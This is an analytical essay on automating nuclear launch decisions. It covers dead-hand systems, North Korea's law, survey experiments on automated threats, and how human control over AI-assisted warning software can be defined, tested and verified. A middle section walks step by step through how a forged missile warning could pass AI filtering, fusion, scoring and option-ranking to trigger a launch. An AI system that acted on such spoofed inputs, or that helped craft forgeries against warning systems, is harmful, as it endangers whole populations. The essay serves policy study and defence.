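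Podvig considers "reactivated" the wrong word because nobody had ever switched the system off, and he adds that the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s. The purchases show a large upgrade, but not which mode Russia uses or would use in a war. Podvig worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when people assess warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. People have caught mistakes there. The missile forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command in error, but only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the mistake.

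### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are leaving American leaders too little time to respond. They point to cruise missiles that are hard to detect, and to hypersonic ones that might strike six minutes after launch. They fear that a president could not assess such an attack, choose a response and transmit an order before the command system failed.

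In the system they propose, the president would approve responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, decide which response fitted it and direct the forces. They acknowledge that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

Lowther and McGiffin presented this as one of four options and did not insist on it. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or place missiles near its rivals so that they too would feel short of time and agree to negotiate. They also had doubts about the AI, because a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but can't practice nuclear war that way. They thought AI was perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack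 and match it to a planned response.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replies that the new weapons have not changed the balance much. Russia's Avangard glider is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time after its launch. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Even a successful surprise attack would leave American missile submarines at sea.

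His point about the submarines is sound. His point about the glider is weaker, because radars would detect a low-flying glider late, which would delay confirmation of the satellite warning. Cruise missiles are the best example for Lowther and McGiffin, but a dead hand would not solve the problem these missiles pose, because software cannot respond to an undetected missile any sooner than a president can.

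O'Brien also objects that an automated system's data would be least reliable when they mattered most. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to flood American sensors with misleading signals. During a war, it would attack the satellites and communication links. Unlike a Go program, which always has the correct positions of the pieces, an automated command system would have no guarantee that its sensor data were real. He recommends mobile command posts, backup equipment and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight.

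Lowther (2019) answered in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics expect perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and in groups. He wrote that nuclear safety has always depended on several layers of protection and that AI would need them too. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect machine, but the proposal would remove one of the existing layers, a person who can doubt the warning, and its authors did not specify what would replace it. They repeated their call in "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever" (War on the Rocks, March 2024).

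### North Korea's law

The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* links the automatic-strike clause in North Korea's 2022 law to South Korean and American exercises that simulated a strike on the North's leadership. Kim Jong Un hoped to deter such a strike by announcing that it would not prevent retaliation.

Another clause suggests that officers rather than a computer would carry out the strike. It has officials appointed by Kim assist him from the decision to its execution, as 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) points out. The analysts expect surviving officers to transmit an order prepared beforehand, without reviewing it.

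They compare a prepared launch order with other ways of surviving the loss of a leader. Kim could name a successor with authority to launch, but a successor might become a rival. He could delegate authority to his generals, but he often replaces senior officers, which suggests that he doesn't trust them much. A prepared order keeps the decision his own even after his death. It also lets him guard against unauthorised use in peacetime, for example by storing warheads and missiles separately.

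The law's trigger is much looser than Perimeter's. It requires only an attack that endangers the command system, not a nuclear explosion or a complete loss of contact. A cyberattack or conventional bombing near a command post might qualify. In *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, Ellen Kim of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warns that automation at lower levels of authority could make a crisis less stable.

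### Why cyber fear works in both directions

Fear of hacking leads some people to demand human control, but it can lead others to want less of it. A person should check a warning if an enemy can feed false data to the warning system, but if an enemy can block or corrupt the president's order, a system that doesn't need the order may seem safer. Lowther lists cyber operations among his main worries about whether American nuclear command would survive an attack.

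States will find it hard to reassure each other on this point. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* explains that a government can count a rival's conventional weapons but cannot estimate the quantity or limits of its cyber capabilities. LawAI also suggests that the prospect of AI-enabled drone assassinations could lead the United States to spread launch authority more widely, or lead more countries to build dead hands. This is speculative, but the Soviet and North Korean systems show that governments do respond to fears for their leaders' survival.

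Automating a launch decision helps mainly against an enemy who can cut communications but not falsify data, because a local system can then act on its own reliable sensors. If the enemy can also falsify sensor data, automation still protects against a blocked launch order, but it lets the enemy fake the conditions that trigger a launch. Loss of communications is a poor trigger in any case, since it also happens by accident, as it did with 50 American missiles in 2010.

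Pre-delegation also removes the need to wait for an order, but it keeps a person who can question the data. Blair calls it America's own version of the doomsday machine. He writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In 1993 he presumed that the arrangements were still in force. The risk of pre-delegation is that a local commander may know too little about the wider situation to judge well.

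Britain has a more restrained arrangement. According to Motherboard, each new prime minister writes a letter with instructions for submarine captains to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The captain can take time to confirm that this has happened, and the instructions may be not to fire.

| Arrangement | What would lead to a launch | What people would do | What an attacker would have to fake or cause |
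|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as deployed | Preliminary command, lost contact and signs of nuclear explosions | Officers in a command post send the order | Signs of nuclear explosions and a break in communications |
| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | A warning that fits a pre-approved response | The president approves responses beforehand | A convincing missile warning |
| North Korea's law | An attack that endangers the command system | Officers probably carry out a prepared order | A report of an attack on the leadership or its communications |
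| American pre-delegation, as Blair describes it | Lost contact and signs of nuclear explosions | A commander decides | The same signs as for Perimeter, well enough to convince the commander |
| British letters | The destruction of the country | A captain follows the prime minister's letter | A lasting appearance that Britain has gone |

### Which states might gain from a dead hand?

A dead hand makes a state safer only if it prevents more disasters than it causes. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack meant to eliminate the leadership, *d* the share of those attacks that the dead hand would deter, and *m* the yearly chance that it would launch by mistake. If a mistaken launch is about as bad as such an attack, the state gains only when *a* × *d* is greater than *m*.

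Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an exposed state faces a one in 100 chance of such an attack each year, and that a dead hand would deter half of those attacks. The state would gain if the system launched by mistake less than once in 200 years. A state with missile submarines at sea might face a chance of only one in 10,000, and a dead hand might deter only a tenth of those attacks because the submarines already deter most enemies. For that state to gain, the system would have to launch by mistake less than once in 100,000 years.

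Neither state could establish that its system was that reliable. The exposed state would need 600 years of service without a mistaken launch to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate was below once in 200 years. Spoofing adds an unknown amount to *m*. A rival has little reason to trigger a launch against itself, but a third party that wanted a war might try.

Exposed leadership strengthens the case for automation more than a small arsenal or short warning times do, because it is the problem a dead hand is best suited to solve. A dead hand does little for a state whose whole arsenal is vulnerable, since it cannot launch missiles that an enemy has already destroyed. It could fire on warning instead, but the state would then accept the full risk of spoofing. Short warning times create pressure to automate, but they also leave less time for a second sensor to expose a false signal.

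The case for automation is strongest for a state that could lose its leader but keep some of its weapons. Even then, delegating launch authority to officers in advance would provide much of the same deterrence and leave a person able to question a false signal. A leader would prefer automation mainly if he distrusted his own officers, which is why North Korea seems the most likely candidate. For the United States, Britain and France, the danger of a false trigger easily outweighs the fear of losing contact because they have submarines at sea.

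Russia also has weapons that would survive an attack, yet it has invested heavily in its command bunker. The American arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Esina (2026) in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. A lecturer at Norway's military academy linked the upgrade to America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Strengthening the bunker is a safer response to that fear than automating the launch decision, because it gives the people inside more time.

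### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate a launch decision to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could lead to the government's own destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that a machine could make the threat more believable, because the prospect of retaliation would not stop it from launching. They compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

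Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European members of NATO if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early warning detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

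The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), reports that about 400 people read about each of the two threats. Compared with those who read about the ordinary threat, those who read about the automated one put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. About 20% of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

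That wording stressed that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the ordinary threat and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. In October 2024, they gave the revised versions to 117 members of parliament. Because this group was small, each member read both versions in random order.

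| | Public, 2023 (800) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of parliament, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it reduce support for defying Putin? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accident seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

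The magazine summary *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first experiment clearly showed both effects. The members of parliament were more willing to back down even though they did not think a launch was more likely. The authors suggest that these politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved.

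The experiments randomly assigned each member of the public one version to read, so they can show that a change in wording altered people's answers. They are much weaker evidence about leaders in a crisis. A prime minister would have intelligence briefings, allies to consult and responsibility for the result. Most members of parliament have never handled a nuclear crisis, and those who saw both versions might have guessed from the differences what the researchers were testing.

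Respondents in the scenario also knew that the automatic system was on, whereas a real government would find it hard to prove this to an enemy without revealing how the system worked. A government might instead falsely claim to have switched it on. If the enemy believed the claim, the government would gain the advantage without the risk, though the enemy might prepare to destroy the system first.

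If the system were real, its trigger would be very vulnerable to spoofing. A false radar track of a NATO aircraft could start a nuclear war that neither side had chosen. The experiments measured how the target of a threat might react, but did not test whether any leader would accept that danger. Even in the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported defying Putin whichever threat they read about.

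### What holds states back

Most leaders want to keep power over nuclear use. A leader who switches on an automatic system loses the freedom to wait, bargain or back down, which is especially valuable in a crisis. But as North Korea's law suggests, the same wish can favour automation if the alternative is to share authority with generals. The wish to keep power discourages automation most where leaders trust someone else to act after their death.

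Secure second-strike forces, which would survive an attack and could retaliate, remove much of the need for haste. But Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, warns that new sensors and large-scale data analysis may make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. If so, states that now see no reason for a dead hand might begin to want one, although they would gain more from hiding their weapons better.

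Military caution is a third restraint. Lowther and McGiffin themselves report that American leaders were reluctant to let computers make the more important assessments and launch decisions, because a failure would be so serious. According to Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Russian military thinkers also see people as the decision-makers for now, although some expect their role to shift towards monitoring what machines do.

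The members of parliament in the survey did not think automation would make an accident more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have trusted governments to test such a system properly before using it. Engineers can test parts of it, as the Soviet Union did in 1984 when it sent a launch order by rocket to a missile thousands of kilometres away. But that exercise could not show whether the system would recognise a real nuclear attack, or refrain from ordering a launch when an enemy imitated one.

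## Can human control be defined and checked?

A state can lose human control of nuclear use without building a dead hand if it keeps a person at every step but lets software take over most of the checking that person used to do. The person then keeps formal control, the authority to say no, but may lose effective control, which also requires the information, time and skill to know when to say no. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military software, warns that such tools can cause unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control".

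### What the promises leave undefined

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have endorsed human control in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026. India did so in February 2026, and in May Russia said that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. But the seven states have never agreed on what human control requires.

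Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states have yet to say which actions must stay under human oversight. One country may take "human control" to mean a person in the loop, whose approval the system needs before it acts, while another may take it to mean a person on the loop, who can stop the system but doesn't have to approve anything. If that person hesitates over a false warning, the system waits under the first arrangement but acts under the second.

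Russia objects to undefined terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, but "a decisive role" is no clearer. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" is more precise. It requires an operator to select and authorise a weapon's targets, but it doesn't specify what the operator must know first.

### A forged warning, step by step

Suppose an adversary forges the signs of a missile attack on a country that uses AI throughout its warning system. Armed forces already use or are developing software for most of the tasks in such a system.

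The software first filters the sensor data, discarding thousands of tracks but keeping the forged ones because the forger made them look like missiles. No person reviews what it kept or discarded. The 2022 commitment requires people to control actions "critical" to informing a decision, but the government can say that sorting tracks is routine. The 2024 statement doesn't apply to this filtering because it covers only the decision itself.

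The software then merges satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into one event on an operator's screen. The operator can no longer tell whether the satellite and radar data agreed independently. The result also depends on the software's definitions, such as which signals count as preparation for a launch. In commercial data platforms the vendor often sets these definitions, and War on the Rocks warns that vendors or AI agents could change them faster than any review could track. An operator who presses "confirm" satisfies a lenient reading of the 2022 commitment but not a strict one, because the operator cannot judge what the button confirms.

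Next, the software scores the threat and reports a 97% chance of attack. How the screen presents the score may matter as much as the number. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". The commander could doubt the score but has no other estimate to compare it with, so passes it on. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events, because AI can be used in intelligence and conventional systems that nobody counts as nuclear.

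Finally, the software ranks the president's options. Staff approved the ranking method months earlier, which the government could call human control. The order of the list is likely to influence a president who has only a few minutes to read it. The list may omit waiting if its designers included only strikes. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) similarly fears that commanders will receive menus that leave out creative solutions. The president then approves the first option, and missile crews turn their keys.

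| Step | What a person does | Is the 2022 commitment satisfied? | Is the 2024 statement satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software filters the sensor data | Sees only the tracks that remain | Yes, if filtering isn't "critical" | Yes, because it doesn't cover this step |
| Software merges the sources | Presses "confirm" | Only if pressing a button counts as control | Yes, because it doesn't cover this step |
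| Software scores the threat | Passes on the score | Only if passing on a number counts as control | Yes, because it doesn't cover this step |
| Software ranks the options | Approved the method months before | Only if approval in advance counts as control | Yes, because it doesn't cover this step |
| The president approves the first option | Makes the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Crews launch the missiles | Carry out the order | Yes | Yes, because it doesn't cover this step |

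In this scenario, a forgery starts a nuclear war without breaching the 2024 statement. The government could also claim to have kept the 2022 commitment if it interpreted the wording itself.

A real president might do better than this one. Advisers could ask what the radars had detected independently, or someone might point out that an attack made no political sense. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would need AI to be more capable than people and extremely hard to manipulate before they trusted it with nuclear decisions. But the president in this example never hands over the decision. A series of upgrades can give software a large influence over a decision even if no single upgrade requires that much trust.

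Conventional war offers some evidence that checking can fail even with people in charge. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American military used AI to help identify targets, which made the process much faster. Agahi warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, citing the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people. Nuclear warning is only loosely comparable, but a president responding to a missile alert would probably have less time to check than people planning air strikes.

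### Measuring whether a check works

Effective control may be easier to test than to define. Examiners could insert forged warnings and simulated warnings of real attacks into exercises, then count how many of each a crew passed on. If the crew passes on a share *t* of real warnings and a share *f* of forged ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a warning is real, not forged, by *t*/*f*. A crew that passes on 90% of real warnings and 10% of forgeries improves the odds ninefold, while one that passes on equal shares of both has formal control but leaves the odds unchanged.

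Examiners would need to see a crew reject 29 forgeries in a row to be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than one in ten. A government could run that many tests within a few years. The examiners would also have to check that the crew still accepted real attacks, because a crew that rejected everything would get a perfect score on forgeries.

Such a test would have limits. Crews might be more sceptical in an exercise than in a crisis, and examiners could use only forgeries they had thought of. The results would also go out of date. A software update might remove data the crew had relied on, and participants at the Federation's 2025 workshop worried that people's skills would fade as they came to depend on machines.

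The United States already tests parts of its nuclear command system, including through simulated Minuteman missile launches twice a year. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the government keeps the performance figures secret, and AI would need new measures of reliability. It would be useful to also test whether people catch forgeries. The government would have good reason to keep those results secret too, since an adversary could learn from a low score that spoofing might work.

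### Why rivals cannot check each other

Arms control inspectors have usually dealt with large objects. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and a state that dug another hundred would have trouble hiding them. To check whether people controlled a rival's warning system, an inspector would have to examine its software, which the rival could copy, alter or replace within minutes of the inspector leaving.

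The inspector would also have to decide where to look. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that many other networks feed into them. Su and colleagues add that China uses the term NC3 mainly for the software of its command systems, while the United States includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and directing its forces. Two states could therefore promise to keep AI out of NC3 and mean quite different things.

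A thorough inspection could make spoofing easier. An inspector who saw the model could help design inputs that would fool it, and one who saw the network plans would learn where to break in. A government therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse inspection, but one that is hiding something could use the same reason as an excuse.

Cryptography could help a state show a rival that its warning software has not changed. The state could give the rival a digital fingerprint of the software, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the code. The rival could later check that the software was the same without having read it. But inspectors would need trusted access to the right computer, and every update would need a new fingerprint. A match also would not show whether the operator was exercising judgment or just pressing a button.

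The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that states manage the risk partly through self-imposed limits. This makes sense for spoofing, because a state that improves its own checks is less likely to fall for a forgery whatever its rivals do.

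### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government systematically checks its own nuclear systems for risks of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* points out that such a review needs no negotiation, treaty or verification.

*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) recounts that an American commission set up under President George H. W. Bush produced more than 50 safety measures in 1992. Congress later ordered a new independent review of the weapons, the command system and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. The review's aims included preventing mistaken use caused by a false warning, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. The findings do not appear to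 be public, so outsiders can't judge how well the review dealt with AI.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines earlier reviews' assumptions that systems mostly behaved as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgement was central. She calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take AI into account and cover intelligence analysis and decision support as well as the command system.

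Such a review could do much to guard against spoofing. Reviewers could trace a warning from the satellite to the president, look for places where all the data passes through one program, and hire a team to forge a warning. But if reviews took place only every few years, engineers would replace software between them, so a government would also need smaller checks after each important update.

The work would be expensive, and qualified people are scarce. Williams notes that advanced AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. The report would also list weaknesses, so any foreign intelligence service would want to steal it. Commanders may dislike outsiders examining their systems, but a fail-safe review probably faces less resistance than the other proposals because it requires no concession to a rival. The Nuclear Threat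 Initiative and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

Andreasen says a review might consider, among other measures, a way to destroy missiles after a mistaken launch. At present, a launch prompted by a forged warning cannot be reversed. A destruct command would allow perhaps 20 or 30 minutes to correct the mistake, but an enemy who learned how to send it could destroy a real retaliatory strike in flight. Military planners would probably object for that reason.

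### The Arms Control Association's proposals

The line between AI that assists nuclear warning and planning and AI that decides on nuclear use is sometimes called a firebreak. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association proposed that states enforce this line by building automatic barriers into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use or escalation that lacked human approval. States would also keep AI warning software physically disconnected from launch authority.

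A physical gap would stop a forged warning from launching missiles directly. It is also easier to inspect than software, although someone could reconnect the cable later. But it would not have helped in the invented scenario, where the false information crossed the gap through a president who believed it. Accepting a gap would be a small concession for any state that has no plan to automate launches, but a state that wanted a dead hand would object.

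The association would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, either in standing war plans or during a conflict. This would remove the software's ranked list and give staff more of a chance to ask whether the attack was real, but it would also slow them down. General Cotton, when he led Strategic Command, hoped to give a president new options in minutes instead of hours, so his former command would probably resist.

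Under its third proposal on AI, nuclear-armed states would regularly report how they use AI in nuclear command to a standing group of government experts. The reports might expose careless designs or at least force officials to describe them. They could not prove that people exercised effective control, and detailed ones might help hackers. The nuclear powers are unlikely to welcome the idea, since none of them voted for the 2025 UN resolution that invited a much looser exchange of information.

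These proposals still need a lot of detail. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) suggests that future talks specify the degree of human control required and set clear red lines. The association is working with a laboratory at Berkeley and a European think tank on a list of specific options, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to hold technical talks on such barriers, but says they have not yet had sustained discussions about how each would put human control into practice.

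### A warning channel without AI

A state could keep a second path from its sensors to its commanders that used no machine learning. Simple software with fixed rules would show the satellite and radar data separately, and a different crew would watch that display. Something like this helped in 1979, when officers compared NORAD's false display with data directly from the sensors.

The second path would guard against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and a display forged on only one path, but not against a fake convincing enough to fool the sensor.

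The state would have to pay for extra equipment and keep a crew trained to read the older display. It would also need a rule for what to do when the two channels disagreed. If both had to report an attack before anyone called the president, a fault in either could suppress a real warning. A better rule might be to call the president even if only one channel reported an attack, and to say that the channels disagreed.

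The crew could not study the thousands of tracks that AI sorts each month, so this second channel would be most useful for checking the few that became warnings. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with alternatives before adopting it, and running the two channels side by side would provide that comparison every day. Commanders who bought AI to cope with too much data may still see the second channel as a step backwards.

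### Pledges not to hack nuclear command

Rival governments could promise not to break into each other's nuclear command networks. If they kept the promise, it would stop the most capable attackers from using one of the main routes to spoofing. It would also make states less likely to mistake spying for preparation for an attack. It would not prevent forged videos or false radar echoes, and it would not bind militant groups, which have a stronger motive to start a war.

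Keeping the promise would mean giving up intelligence about whether a rival was preparing to launch, and perhaps a way to disable its weapons in wartime. Intelligence agencies and war planners would therefore object. A weaker pledge might allow spying but forbid planting false data or disrupting the network. However, all three require much the same access, so a state that found an intruder could not tell whether the pledge still held.

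When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, it is hard to decide what a pledge not to attack nuclear command systems should cover. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. A pledge that covered the shared networks would also protect much of an enemy's conventional war effort, while one that left them out would leave part of the nuclear system open to attack.

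A government also could not be sure of detecting a violation. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found in 2013 that American military systems were vulnerable to cyberattack and that the government was "not prepared to defend against this threat", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A pledge would not justify relaxing defences, but it would still give a leader a reason to turn down a risky operation, which may be its main value.

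### Crisis lines

A secure line lets a leader who has received a warning ask the other government what is happening. This would be especially useful if a third party had faked the attack, because both governments would want to expose the deception. Murphy, who wrote *Two Black Boxes*, is from the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system that could help prevent a conflict from starting or escalating.

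A denial alone proves little, since a government that had launched an attack would deny it too. The caller needs evidence that is hard to fake. For example, the other side might offer to show its missiles still in their silos, or explain an unusual rocket launch that the caller's sensors could follow. Officers would have to agree beforehand on what to offer, because they could not negotiate this while a missile was in flight.

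An attacker could also forge the call itself, as the impostor did during the Mumbai attacks. Written messages with strong authentication would be safer than a familiar voice. The equipment costs little by military standards, but trained staff must be at both ends of the line at all hours. States may also break off contact for political reasons, as China did when it suspended arms control talks in 2024.

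### Delaying retaliation

The most direct remedy for a forged missile warning is to wait for proof of an attack, because no missiles will land if the warning is forged. Falcone and colleagues favour a version called "decide-under-attack", proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike by some or all of the nuclear forces. The order might include the submarines and silo missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If it was real and the president died, the forces could still retaliate.

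Falcone and colleagues argue that the proposal would help against both forms of spoofing. A rival would gain less from hiding real missiles, because it would still expect retaliation. If someone faked an attack, crews would have time to discover that it was fake.

They also acknowledge that an attacker might send a convincing false warning through several systems, wait for the president to order a delayed strike, and then cut communications so that the cancellation never arrived. They reply that other communication channels would still work because no missiles would have destroyed them. That is reasonable, but it depends on the attacker failing to block all of those channels.

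The most important factor is what the forces would do if they heard nothing more. If they launched when the delay ran out, the system would resemble the early Soviet design that planners abandoned because they might have been unable to stop it. Suppose an attacker who had tricked a president into giving such an order could block the cancellation one time in ten. The delay would then prevent nine out of ten of the mistaken launches. Also requiring confirmed nuclear explosions before launch would prevent nearly all the rest, but a real attack might destroy the means of confirming it.

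Supporters of launch on warning would resist any delay because the United States could lose some of its silo missiles while it waited. Their objection is weaker for a country with submarines at sea than for one that could lose most of its weapons in a first strike.

The Arms Control Association also wants states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A sole-purpose policy would do little about a forged missile attack, since a president who believed the forgery would think deterrence had already failed. It would help more against false reports of a conventional invasion, because such an invasion would no longer be grounds for nuclear use.

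### Forethought's three safeguards

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an October paper for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) asks how armed forces could stay safe as machines replace officers and soldiers. Loyal machines would pass down a bad order that people in a chain of command could question or refuse. Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from how states control nuclear weapons.

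Integrity of command ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, mainly through authentication codes and secure communications. It would stop a forged launch order, but not a genuine order based on a forged warning.

Containment limits how much of a force any one part of the system can control, and avoids weaknesses that all the parts share. For warning, this would mean using separately built programs for satellites and radars, so that one poisoned set of training data could not corrupt both. A state might also limit how many missiles a president could launch before anyone had confirmed an explosion. Separate programs cost more to build and maintain, and a launch limit would weaken the threat of a massive immediate response.

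Soundness of command means checking orders from the top, either by requiring more than one person to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. It is the only one of the three that could stop a genuine order based on a false warning. A second person would help most if they had a separate source of information. Subordinates would help less, because an order to retaliate against an apparent nuclear attack might look lawful to a missile crew.

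Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it. Such a limit usually needs the commander's agreement. American presidents would therefore have to accept a limit on their sole authority to order nuclear use, or Congress would have to try to impose one. Delayed retaliation may be easier for a president to accept because it adds an option without giving anyone else a veto.
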